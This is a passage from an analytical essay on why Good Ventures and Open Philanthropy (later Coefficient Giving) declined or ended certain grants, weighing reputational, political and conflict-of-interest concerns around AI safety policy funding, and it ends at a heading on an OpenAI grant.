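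Habryka also had limited experience of the arrangement. He was a grantee with a serious grievance, and by his own account he got little time with his grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. He knew several employees well enough to hear their complaints, but he couldn't see the recommendations that reached Good Ventures or what happened to them.

When the episode appeared on LessWrong, readers argued over whether Habryka had been fair to Moskovitz. One commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* collected Moskovitz's remarks about energy, attention and responsibility, and said that reducing them to a concern about reputation lost important nuance and made him look bad. Another thought Moskovitz had confirmed the account in broad outline and was uncomfortable with what it implied. The first commenter reads Moskovitz's words more accurately. But Habryka's claim about the filter doesn't depend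 on the donor's motive, because staff who can't explain a doubtful project will drop it whether Moskovitz is worried about his reputation or his time.

Another reader offered a gloomier theory, in which closer contact wouldn't help much. Under this theory, donors who can't evaluate unusual projects hire people to do it, but choose them according to their own taste, and over time only the evaluators who please the donors remain. The reader gave no evidence about Open Philanthropy's hiring, and Moskovitz's remark that many employees disagreed with him counts against the theory.

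A reply to this theory summarized Habryka as saying that Open Philanthropy would do a fine job if Good Ventures didn't constrain it. Habryka corrected this, saying he considered the constraints large but thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was bad even apart from them. He was much less confident of the second claim. He guessed that it would probably have been good for the world if Karnofsky were still in charge. So although Habryka wants the staff's views to get more consideration, he doesn't think their judgment is good enough either.

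## Reputational cost to the funder

Moskovitz counted reputation among his reasons, though he thought "PR risk" was too narrow a name for them. A grantee's conduct or image can hurt its funder if someone can connect the two and has a motive to publicize the connection. The connection is easy to find when the funder publishes its grants. A journalist, a political opponent or a rival in the same movement may have a motive to publicize it.

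How a funder should respond to bad publicity depends on who gets hurt. Suppose a newspaper reports that the director of a small AI safety group made racist remarks, and it names the group's main funder.

- **The donor** may face hostile attention or lose political influence. Another donor who is less exposed, or who minds less, could take over the grant.
- **The funder's other grantees** may lose partners who don't want to deal with anyone on the same list. A new donor with no ties to them would help here too.
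- **The whole field** may suffer if officials become less willing to listen to anyone who warns about AI. Changing the donor does nothing about this, because the officials are reacting to the group and not to whoever pays for it.

A small grant can do as much damage to a funder's reputation as a large one. As a made-up example, a $100,000 grant might have a 1% chance of causing a scandal that would set back the funder's other work as much as losing $20 million. The expected damage is $200,000, which brings the real cost of the grant to $300,000, so the project must do three times as much good per dollar as a grant that only just merits funding. If the chance is 0.1%, the project must do only 20% more good per dollar. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of scandal from a 0.1% chance, so a cautious funder and a relaxed one could reach opposite decisions about the same group without either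 making an obvious mistake.

Good Ventures also has more to lose than most donors because it funds so much of the field, whereas a donor with a single grantee has no others to protect. A large funder can therefore be right to decline a grant that a small donor would be right to make, as long as the damage would fall on the funder or its other grantees. If the damage would fall on the whole field, a small donor who makes the grant is ignoring harm to others.

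Moskovitz's complaint about the phrase "PR risk" began with a misunderstanding. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and his wife had strong opinions about work that would hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them more trouble. Moskovitz agreed because he took the second part to mean trouble other than harm to their reputation. Readers missed this, and he thought it led them to the wrong remedy. He wanted other funders to share the work of making and defending decisions, as well as the blame. He also complained that his "attack surface" was too large, and explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about exactly where he drew the line on what to fund.

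### The San Francisco prosecutor

The clearest example of harm to the donors themselves comes from outside AI. Moskovitz wrote that he and Tuna were "known (and largely reviled)" in San Francisco for supporting Chesa Boudin, the city's district attorney. By his account, their only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that supported him in later years. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, and he didn't vote in the recall. The couple put out a statement explaining this, which helped a little but didn't substantially change the story people told.

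Voters removed Boudin in June 2022. Reform groups defended his record in the Vera Institute of Justice's *Criminal legal system, racial justice, and progressive advocates statement on recall* (2022), which praised him for sending thousands of people to mental health and addiction programs. The ACLU of Northern California, which also sided with him, wrote that the recall campaign had drawn more than $7 million in donations. Boudin's opponents therefore had plenty of money and a good reason to investigate his backers.

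San Franciscans may have had more reason than a single grant to link Moskovitz and Tuna to Boudin. In late 2019 Open Philanthropy listed criminal justice grants of $10 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice and $4 million to Impact Justice. Moskovitz didn't name the group he had in mind, and it may be neither of these, but the couple were plainly large donors to the cause. *Chesa Boudin*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, describes them as founders of Real Justice PAC, the political committee that sponsored a campaign against the recall. If that's correct, San Franciscans had a better reason to make the link than Moskovitz allowed. Campaign finance filings would be much better evidence than a database entry.

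If Moskovitz's account is right, investigating the 2019 project more carefully would not have helped, because the trouble came from something the group did later for other reasons. To avoid this, a funder would have to guess which grantees would enter a local political fight years afterward.

### FTX and Wytham Abbey

The collapse of the FTX exchange in November 2022 hurt the reputations of its founder's grantees and of other funders. The founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes. His foundation was separate from Moskovitz's Good Ventures, and Moskovitz had welcomed it because he no longer felt like the only large donor. But he found that having another foundation didn't protect him. He wrote that outsiders saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

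People who had taken FTX's money could also face financial costs. Weiss (2023) reported in *‘Invest in them or some stuff, idk’* that the bankrupt exchange's estate sued the investment firm K5 Global to recover $700 million. The estate also demanded almost $5 million that it alleged had helped pay for Lighthaven, Lightcone's event venue in Berkeley, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Habryka denied that FTX money had paid for the purchase.

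In his essay *Works in Progress*, Moskovitz discussed the lessons of FTX and argued for obeying the law as a rule instead of asking each time whether breaking it would do more good. One reader replied that he had left out the community's failure to notice the problem. Moskovitz answered that people should press any future donor with mysterious finances to accept an audit, but he doubted that the next scandal would look anything like FTX and predicted that people would miss it too. He thought the real difficulty had been the lack of a "smoking gun", without which it is very hard to remove a powerful person.

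This prediction fits his preference for broad cuts. Habryka, by contrast, thought Open Philanthropy could have reduced the damage from FTX by acting earlier and responding better afterward. He also claimed that the people who had done most for the community's reputation after the collapse were among those who lost most from the 2024 cuts. He didn't name them, so the claim is hard to check.

The purchase of Wytham Abbey, the Oxford event venue, caused a simpler kind of embarrassment, one that didn't require anyone to hold offensive views or break a law. One forum commenter observed that buying the abbey wasn't weird, but that to many people it looked inconsistent with effective altruism's values. A movement that asks donors to compare the cost of saving lives will get awkward questions about a grand building, even if the purchase makes financial sense. This kind of reputational damage is also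 the easiest to avoid, because people can hold the same workshops somewhere plainer.

### Manifest and decoupling

The dispute over the rationality community was harder to settle because the two sides disagreed about how to treat people with offensive opinions. Many rationalists value decoupling, which means judging an idea or project separately from the other views and associations of the people behind it. A strict decoupler will listen to a good argument about forecasting from someone with repugnant opinions on race.

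In June 2024 Lighthaven hosted Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. The Guardian reported that events at the venue had given a platform to prominent people linked to scientific racism. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), written by an attendee under a pseudonym, called the article flawed but agreed with its main claim. The attendee counted eight special guests at Manifest and a related event who were associated with eugenics or "human biodiversity", a label for claims about genetic differences between races. The attendee had mostly enjoyed the events, but thought outsiders would hold them against effective altruism and wanted more distance between the two communities.

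The organizer who had invited most of the speakers replied that few of the 57 people on the festival's website were controversial. He had considered whether each person had something interesting to add, and he didn't endorse everything they believed. He found some posts by one of them distasteful. He also wrote that no effective altruist funder had sponsored the festival, which relied on ticket sales and corporate sponsors.

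The link to Good Ventures was therefore indirect, since it had supported the venue's owner rather than chosen the speakers. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Lightcone named Open Philanthropy, SFF and, in 2022, FTX's charitable fund as its main sources of income, and said it had bought the venue with a loan from Tallinn.

The timing is evidence against some readers' later conclusion that Manifest caused Good Ventures to drop the rationality community. The Guardian published its article on June 16, two days after Berger posted the announcement, and Good Ventures had told the affected grantees even earlier. But one of Manifest's speakers had already caused a backlash in 2023, so earlier incidents of the same kind could have influenced the decision.

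Moskovitz objected to what he saw as a norm among rationalists of making room for such people, even at events that others hosted. He thought decoupling had become "a kind of purity test", in which the most extreme people were welcome if they held at least one unpopular but true opinion. He wrote that he couldn't choose the community's norms, but added, "I can control whether I fuel it."

Habryka called this a poor description. He said rationalists don't dismiss someone on one topic because of shunned opinions on another, but are very selective about whom they come to respect. He also thought any healthy forum would host people its creators found despicable, and saw his job as letting readers judge for themselves. Another commenter thought LessWrong was no edgier than the Effective Altruism Forum, and that Manifest was barely more of a rationalist event than an effective altruist one.

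Habryka is right that a funder can decouple a person's ideas from their other views too much or too little, but listening to someone and paying for their audience are separate decisions. A donor can accept that a racist is right about prediction markets and still not want to pay for the venue where he speaks. SFF also declined to decouple completely when it withdrew its recommendation for Wentworth over his public statements. Moskovitz was by then helping to fund SFF's main round, so we can't infer from this what Tallinn would have done alone.

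Under the attendee's post, one commenter argued that "controversial" was the wrong word for the problem. The commenter said people can argue fiercely about nuclear power or quantum mechanics without making anyone feel unwelcome, but calling some participants inferior drives them away. Another commenter replied that every belief will put somebody off, and that deferring to people who are offended gives them a veto over who may speak.

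Some people do avoid events because of who is speaking, though the worry about a veto is fair. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank said he avoided Manifest because of some of its speakers. A Black attendee nearly stayed away for the same reason but went and had a good time overall, despite walking past a conversation about why Black people supposedly perform badly. If enough people stay away, a field loses useful contributors, even without press coverage.

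### Digital minds

Moskovitz worried about the subject of digital minds research, not about anyone's behavior. In June 2024 he suggested that the research encouraged people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He soon withdrew this explanation, but still thought a different funder would reduce the problems he had raised.

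If the *Terminator* worry is correct, most of the harm falls on AI safety as a field. A new funder would help only if the public connects the two subjects because they share a donor, rather than because both are about AI.

Forum users disagreed about how the public would react to research on digital minds. One said that even highly educated friends found the research strange, and imagined a hostile story about millions of dollars spent on robot minds that don't exist yet. Habryka replied that people can misrepresent any subject, and that intelligent people would see why the question was worth asking. Neither had much evidence beyond their own conversations. Researchers could get better evidence from an inexpensive experiment that showed people two descriptions of the same AI safety group, one of which mentioned work on digital minds, and asked how seriously they took the group's warnings.

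### Whether distance protects a donor

An endowment for an independent grantmaker would put some distance between the donors and the grants, but Moskovitz's team had convinced him that critics would blame him anyway, and he gave the Boudin affair as an example. Critics could still accurately say where the money came from. An endowment can even leave a donor worse off, because the donor can no longer stop a grant but still has to answer for it, so a donor who mainly wants to avoid blame should probably keep the money. Habryka added that donors lose other people's trust when they use intermediaries to hide their support for something.

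Moskovitz preferred to find donors with their own money and convictions. One commenter doubted that this would improve the movement's image, because other funders might be less careful than Good Ventures. FTX had quickly funded projects that, in the commenter's view, looked bad and reflected badly on Open Philanthropy. News articles also kept calling Lighthaven an effective altruist venue even though Open Philanthropy wasn't funding it. The commenter wanted more funders and better publicity but didn't expect to get both. Moskovitz claimed only that spreading risky projects across funders sometimes reduces some of the risks.

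### Whether avoiding controversy works

One objection to the cuts is that they did not address the main sources of bad press. A commenter who searched for negative coverage of Open Philanthropy and effective altruism found that it was mostly about AI risk, FTX and billionaires' influence, and that the areas Good Ventures left had hardly come up, with the possible exception of Wytham Abbey. Moskovitz replied that there would still be a lot of negative attention, but that he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR". In other words, fewer controversial grants should mean fewer bad stories.

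A funder that cares a great deal about AI safety can reasonably accept hostile articles about that work and save its patience by avoiding them elsewhere. But if the areas it abandoned had attracted almost no coverage, dropping them couldn't have prevented many hostile articles. The argument would then depend on Moskovitz being right that those areas would have caused trouble later or were already harming him in other ways.

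Habryka objected that less controversy also means less admiration. He believed that unusual ideas and the institutions behind them had helped attract Tallinn and two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. His examples included the Future of Humanity Institute, LessWrong, MIRI, and research on wild animals and the distant future. A commenter made a similar case about animal welfare. They argued that some of the projects they considered most cost-effective, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, got funded only because effective altruists had been willing to explore strange ideas.

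Moskovitz found it counterintuitive that anything Open Philanthropy had funded had led the three donors to get involved, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as Good Ventures expanded, and believed the two were related. Both men could be right, because a strange idea can attract one billionaire and put off several others. Those who were put off are much harder to count because they don't appear in lists of donors.

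Habryka also suspected that Good Ventures had made itself an easier target, because critics who see a funder give way to reputational threats have a reason to make more of them. He was less sure of this than of his other arguments, and Moskovitz didn't answer it directly. Critics can probably tell more easily that pressure works when a funder drops a grantee the week after a hostile article than when it leaves several areas at once without saying which.

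Habryka also suggested that Moskovitz didn't need to defend his grants at all. He argued that people let billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without demanding an explanation, so they would probably tolerate unexplained donations too. But a grant, unlike a yacht, can affect the funder's other grantees. When a funder supports hundreds of organizations that are trying to influence policy, a scandal at one can make it harder for the others to get meetings with policymakers.

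### The chilling effect

The sharpest dispute was about grantees who never lose a grant but avoid unusual work in case it offends the donor. Habryka thought that usually nobody tells a group to stay quiet, but groups that don't take the hint get less and less money.

A more sympathetic critic, who didn't mind some political caution, also thought that people close to Open Philanthropy felt pressure to check with one another before speaking publicly. This critic doubted that the Center for AI Safety's well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI would have appeared if its organizer had belonged to that circle. That is a guess, but if a funder's caution discourages plain warnings about AI, it does serious harm to the cause it was supposed to protect.

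Moskovitz acknowledged the chilling effect, which he hadn't intended, and Habryka offered to send him examples as he noticed them. The obvious remedy would be to publish clear limits and let grantees do as they liked within them, but Moskovitz preferred to disclose less. This saved him arguments but left grantees to guess what the limits were. Telling grantees the limits privately would be a sensible compromise, though they would probably leak.

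People are also afraid to annoy organizations other than Good Ventures. The attendee who criticized Manifest used a pseudonym in case the post damaged future dealings with rationalists, and thought the festival's organizers and Lightcone might resent it. An anonymous survey could ask grantees which projects or public statements they had dropped, and whose reaction they had feared. Without such a survey, the evidence for the chilling effect is mostly Habryka's reports and Moskovitz's willingness to believe them.

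### Evidence of a reputational gain

Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2024 exits improved the reputation of Good Ventures, its grantees or AI safety. Moskovitz offered no figures when he defended the exits. One critic who was sympathetic to political caution thought Open Philanthropy had ended up with the worst of both worlds, avoiding weird projects but still having a poor reputation among many journalists and policy experts. The critic thought this reputation was partly unfair and partly due to the organization's reluctance to speak openly.

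The best evidence of a gain is that Coefficient's funding from other donors grew in 2025, which fits Moskovitz's belief that a less controversial movement would attract more funders. But Open Philanthropy had also begun trying much harder to find such donors, and AI had become far more prominent, so both may also have contributed. Good Ventures also reopened some of the excluded areas before the year ended. Coefficient could learn more by asking its new donors whether any of the abandoned work would have put them off.

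## Political exposure

A funder may turn down a policy group for political reasons even if nobody finds the group embarrassing. The funder may not want to pay for work that helps the other party, or may expect the government to retaliate. The group could also look bad at home for taking the funder's money because of the country it comes from.

### Right-of-center AI policy work

Muehlhauser wrote in November 2024 that reducing AI risk wasn't an inherently liberal or conservative goal, and that almost all the U.S. work his colleagues funded dealt with both parties. But most people working on AI policy were personally left of center, and so were most of the policymakers they knew. He therefore thought that AI policy work for conservative audiences was "especially urgent and neglected", and said his team regularly recommended such projects to several funders.

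One reader noticed that he hadn't named Good Ventures as one of them and asked about it. The reader didn't object to donors following their own values, but thought such an important funder should be open about what it won't support. Someone who cares about work that Good Ventures won't fund might do more good by earning money to donate to it than by taking a job in it.

Muehlhauser disclosed only then that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some of this advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant, but he didn't say.

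Moskovitz's own politics are the obvious explanation, though Good Ventures didn't give one. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by a conservative group hostile to him, puts his political donations at $135 million, all of it to Democrats. Campaign finance records would be a better source. A donor with those politics may fear that a conservative think tank will do good work on AI and then use its larger staff and reputation to fight for things he opposes. After the Boudin affair, Moskovitz had reason to worry about what a grantee might later do with money he had given for something else.

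### The dispute over 95%

Muehlhauser didn't think Good Ventures' reluctance should change anyone's plans much. His team had searched for right-of-center projects for years and found only a few that met its standards. Other donors had millions, maybe tens of millions, of dollars available for this work, so he thought good projects were scarcer than money. Good Ventures also funded work that reached Republicans, such as a fellowship program run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government.

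Habryka disagreed, writing that Good Ventures still accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that the other donors rejected most of what staff sent them. A conservative group that Good Ventures wouldn't support therefore had much less chance of getting money, and people thinking of starting one would know that. Muehlhauser replied that the 95% claim "isn't true" and that it was not true of his own team either.

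The two men were partly counting different things. Habryka left out any grant that another donor would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice. On that measure, he offered to bet that Good Ventures accounted for more than 90% of the 2024 total across all causes. He admitted that its share could be much lower in AI governance, which he knew less about. When given the example of a pooled fund that would receive about $20 million a year from other donors, he credited Open Philanthropy with half of that money. He estimated Good Ventures' own grants at about $600 million a year, so other donors would need roughly three such funds to pass 5% of the total.

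Other donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy directed in 2024, so Muehlhauser was right on a simple count. But if half of that 15% would have gone to the same groups anyway, excluding it raises Good Ventures' share from 85% to about 92%, and Habryka wins his bet. He would lose only if more than about 63% of the other donors' money depended on Open Philanthropy's advice, and nobody has published the actual share.

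A conservative think tank can't learn much about its own chances from either percentage, because both are averages that include malaria nets and chicken welfare. If Good Ventures won't fund a kind of work, that work needs another funder. To prove his point, Muehlhauser would need to list the right-of-center proposals that his team thought were good enough to fund and show that each got about as much money as it needed without a long delay. He said that his team had "consistently" been able to help such work find funding, but he gave no list.

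Habryka would need to name good groups that stayed short of money, or people who gave up on starting one because of Good Ventures. He knew of one or two right-of-center projects that he thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to, but they eventually found funding. Muehlhauser guessed that his colleagues just hadn't thought the projects were great opportunities.

A little outside evidence supports Habryka. A month later, Todd listed a new AI fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Republican-leaning think tank, among the programs that could use more money. He also expected each additional fellow to add less than the last, so his listing doesn't show that the extra places would have met Open Philanthropy's standard for funding.

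Good Ventures' reluctance could itself be causing the shortage of good proposals. If capable conservatives hear that the largest funder isn't interested, some will take other jobs. Staff will then see few good proposals and conclude that money isn't the problem. Muehlhauser and Habryka could both be right, since every good proposal Muehlhauser saw could have been funded even if, as Habryka argues, there would have been more of them without that reluctance.

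Coefficient has been able to test Habryka's claim since October 2025, when Good Ventures became open to a wider range of this work. If strong right-of-center proposals have since become much more common relative to other policy proposals, that would support the claim. The evidence would be imperfect, because Republicans have also become more interested in AI for other reasons.

### The Foundation for American Innovation

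Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for the Foundation for American Innovation's research and advocacy on AI safety policy. It later recommended another $423,500, which it described as an exit grant without saying why it was ending its support. The main evidence that politics was the reason is Todd's list, which gives the foundation as an example of the Republican-leaning think tanks that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

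Without funding from Good Ventures, the Foundation for American Innovation's revenue grew from $5 million in 2024 to around $20 million in 2025, according to unaudited figures in *FAI’s 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). That increase is about 15 times the two Open Philanthropy grants combined.

| Source of 2025 revenue | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and nonprofits | 56% | $11 million |
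| Industry and venture capital | 31% | $6 million |
| Individuals | 13% | $3 million |

The Foundation for American Innovation names many of its supporters. They include conservative funders, such as the Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, and the Hewlett and Knight foundations, which aren't conservative. Its corporate supporters and event sponsors include Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

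The list also includes Coefficient Giving and SFF, but it covers both past and current supporters, so it doesn't show that Coefficient has started funding the group again. A grant dated after October 2025 would show that.

It's also unclear how much of the new money goes to AI safety. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records a two-year, $1.7 million grant to the think tank in 2025, but for a project on reforming the federal government. AI is one of the think tank's four largest programs, and "AI" can mean building more data centers as well as preventing catastrophes.

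The new donors may also want different things from AI policy. Companies and investors gave about $6 million in one year, far more than Open Philanthropy ever gave, and some of them would lose money under strict regulation. The foundation generally takes no institutional positions and lets its staff disagree publicly with one another. There is no evidence here that donors changed its advice, but a funder that cares about safety has less influence over a group it no longer supports.

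Good Ventures left at an unlucky time. Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress in November 2024, and the foundation says Politico later called it a major force in the federal government's AI agenda. Nobody could have been sure of that when Good Ventures left, but a funder that supports groups close to both parties is less exposed to an election result.

### Attacks on the funder's work in Washington

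A large donor also has to consider how hostile politicians or journalists might use a grant against it. The first major attack on Open Philanthropy's policy funding was a Politico investigation published on October 13, 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It suggested that the network's focus on an AI apocalypse could crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

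Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the organization was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The criticism continued in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cited the $2.9 million that Horizon had received from Open Philanthropy to get started.

Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy's AI staff spent almost no time advocating for particular policies, and that its grantees often argued for different and sometimes nearly opposite policies. That is a fair answer to the idea that the fellows all took instructions from one place, but a weaker answer to the complaint that one donor had funded so many of the people discussing the subject.

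By 2026 many of the critics were on the right, and they accused the same funder of trying to hold the AI industry back:

- The Bull Moose Project placed Moskovitz at the center of a $43 billion political "machine" and called for scrutiny of the fellowships.
- On June 4, three House Republicans asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns to slow American AI, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.
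- On July 21, six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups, in a letter published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026). They wanted to know whether any groups campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents.
- On September 15, Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, presented critics' claims on Fox News that Moskovitz's network was fueling a coordinated campaign of AI alarmism.
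- Later in September, a memo circulated in the White House that attacked effective altruism as catastrophist and cultish, according to an Axios report cited by Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA y por qué choca con Donald Trump*.

Some of these attacks had little to do with Coefficient. The July letter was mainly about China and Russia and didn't mention Coefficient. The Bull Moose Project reached its $43 billion figure by including about $38 billion that donors had only promised to give, much of it from Anthropic's founders. It also counted all $3.9 billion of the grants it attributed to Coefficient, although Muehlhauser had written in 2024 that AI was a minority of Coefficient's work.

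The administration mostly attacked effective altruism as a whole. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* traces the feud to a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". The department's secretary called the philosophy "defective altruism", according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted in the Hindustan Times. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported in November that David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, described groups tied to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

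The AI industry has targeted politicians more than donors. WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political committee called Leading the Future to oppose candidates who want regulation. The committee had $100 million to spend. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that it spent more than $8 million of that in the summer of 2026 against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Good Ventures can't respond in kind, because U.S. tax law bars private foundations from paying for election campaigns and from earmarking grants for lobbying, whatever they think of the applicant.

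### Whether the attacks changed any grants

No public evidence shows that any of these attacks affected a particular grant. The closest evidence is a letter to the Center for AI Policy in which Open Philanthropy partly blamed "political sensitivities" for the shortage of donors to lobbying groups, but it didn't mention any attack.

The Politico investigation came eight months before Good Ventures announced its exits, so it could have contributed to them. But it mainly targeted the fellowships, and in November 2024 Muehlhauser still cited Horizon as an example of work Good Ventures funded. If Good Ventures had been dropping whatever drew hostile coverage in Washington, Horizon should have been among the first it dropped. The attacks of 2026 came too late to explain the exits, and Coefficient was planning to increase its AI grants sharply that year.

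People sometimes have good reason to fear retaliation even when they can't point to a grant that the fear stopped. Moskovitz's remark about retribution in June 2024 is the best evidence that he felt this fear. But he was talking about his national political work during an election year, "a stressful side hustle" that he kept up anyway, not about AI policy grants. The indirect effect may be larger, since a donor already worried about one political fight is less willing to make a small grant that could start another.

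The danger has probably grown since then. The Bull Moose Project itself describes how the administration barred Anthropic from federal agencies and labeled it a supply-chain risk. A foundation has less to lose in that way because it doesn't sell software to the government, but it could still face investigations, and its grantees could lose access to officials.

Losing access can make a grant harmful even if the money is well spent. Suppose a small group meets with 50 Republican offices a year and persuades 20% of them, or ten. A grant lets it meet with 100, but opponents use the donor's name to discredit it and its success rate falls to 8%, so it persuades only eight. These figures are invented, but a conservative group could reasonably turn down Moskovitz's money for this reason, and a considerate funder could decline to offer it. The Foundation for American Innovation still names Coefficient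 on its public list of supporters, so it evidently doesn't think the association does that much damage.

Dropping conservative groups wouldn't protect Good Ventures from these critics. The Bull Moose Project mainly complains that the money favors Democrats and left-leaning causes, and grants to right-of-center groups would weaken that complaint. The critics of 2023 and 2026 also wanted different things, so a funder that moved away from AI companies to satisfy Politico could look more hostile to the industry, which the administration objects to.

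AFP quotes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families". Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed shrimp two years earlier, as part of its 2024 exits. Moskovitz can cite this as evidence that he was right to expect trouble from small, strange-sounding areas. But leaving the area didn't prevent the criticism, because the critics were attacking a whole movement and had no reason to check who still funded the work.

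Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance for the movement to open up, because people were now curious. At Coefficient Giving, Watney, the new head of U.S. AI policy, also runs government relations, according to the organization, so the person who oversees policy grants is also responsible for its standing in Washington. That could help him defend a controversial grant to officials, or make him more reluctant to approve one.

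The threat from Congress should ease in 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers, and of the power to issue subpoenas, on January 3. By December, Democrats had named targets including Google, Nvidia and companies that sell technology to the Department of Homeland Security. The Justice Department will still answer to Trump, so a donor who feared an investigation in 2026 still has reason to worry.

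### When American money is the problem

Policy groups outside the United States may not want a grant from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser wrote that local funders were more appropriate for some of them. Todd had found many such groups wary of American money, and he suggested that donors outside the United States look at groups in their own countries. His examples included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a leading British think tank on AI safety, and CeSIA, which is trying to build up the field in France.

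A French think tank would understandably hesitate to take money from an American donor. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so if the think tank asks for light rules, critics can accuse it of protecting those companies. If it asks for strict rules, officials may wonder why the donor, a Facebook co-founder, is paying for advice on how France should regulate his industry. Even if the advice is sound, the think tank has to spend time explaining its funding.

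American groups have the same problem with foreign money. The Foundation for American Innovation refuses all money from foreign governments, and from companies and people with substantial ties to countries such as China and Russia. The House members who wrote to the Justice Department in July would presumably be suspicious of a foreign donor who paid for an American campaign on export controls, even one from a friendly country. Todd mentioned some opportunities in China that only Chinese citizens can fund.

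These cases rarely leave a record, because the group doesn't apply for a grant and the funder doesn't offer one. Coefficient funds grantees abroad, so being foreign doesn't by itself rule a group out.

A funder that doesn't much like a group may also find it convenient to say "You would be better off with a local donor." A think tank that has decided to avoid American money loses nothing in that case, but one that would gladly have taken the grant should ask whether the funder would recommend it to a donor in its own country. If the funder wouldn't, nationality probably wasn't the main objection.

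## Conflicts of interest and ties to AI companies

A group that accepts American money may still object to money linked to an AI company. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

A conflict of interest arises when someone's private interests could influence their professional decisions. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* and Stanford's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* also include cases where other people might merely perceive such an influence. A grantmaker can therefore have a conflict without having done anything wrong.

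Conflicts of interest could leave a safety group without a grant in three ways. A funder might turn the group down because someone on the funder's staff has a personal connection to the group. A funder with a stake in an AI company might avoid paying for criticism of that company. Or the group might refuse the money so that people trust its findings. Some groups have openly refused money for this reason, but it is much harder to show that a funder's ties affected its decision.

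### What the usual remedies can fix

Coefficient's grant investigators must keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and other ties that overlap with their grants, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle each conflict. This could include having the investigator tell the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer, recusing the investigator from the grant, selling a financial stake, or finding a different funder.

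| Remedy | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Colleagues can discount a biased opinion | The person with the tie still takes part |
| Independent reviewer | Someone without the tie checks the case | The reviewer may be a colleague or friend of the person with the tie |
| Recusal | The person with the tie no longer decides | Colleagues may still know what that person wants, and they lose that person's expertise |
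| Divestment | The person no longer gains if the company does well | A marriage, friendship or old loyalty remains |
| A different funder | The group doesn't depend on the conflicted donor | The new funder may have ties of its own |

Recusal works best when the conflict concerns a single organization. The *Editorial standards and ethics* of Transformer, an AI publication, bar reporters from directly covering an AI company that employs their spouse but let them write about the wider industry. The same rule would be less effective for a grantmaker, because a grant for research on AI regulation could easily affect Anthropic's value even though the money doesn't go to Anthropic.

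A similar problem arose in 2026 when Matt Clifford, who chairs a British government-backed innovation agency, took a senior job at Anthropic. The company said he would recuse himself from matters involving it and that the agency's executives would still make the spending decisions (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). These arrangements cover a contract for Anthropic, but it's less clear what he should do when the agency discusses its priorities for AI as a whole.

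Recusal also requires someone else who can do the work. Coefficient considers whether other reviewers are available when it chooses a remedy, so a small team may have to use a weaker one. When its technical safety team had only three investigators, one recusal would have left two people to handle the application. A personal tie could therefore delay a grant even if nobody held the tie against the applicant.

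Nobody seems to have documented a case in which Open Philanthropy refused a grant because of a friendship or marriage. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* argued that ruling out such grants would mean passing over some of the organization's best opportunities. Investigators had to tell the people who approved grants about such relationships. Open Philanthropy published many of these disclosures until August 2017, when it generally stopped and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Internal disclosure may well improve a decision, but a rejected applicant can't find out that the investigator is close to a rival.

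The current policy covers Coefficient's team members. The public summary has no rules for the donors.

### The OpenAI grant

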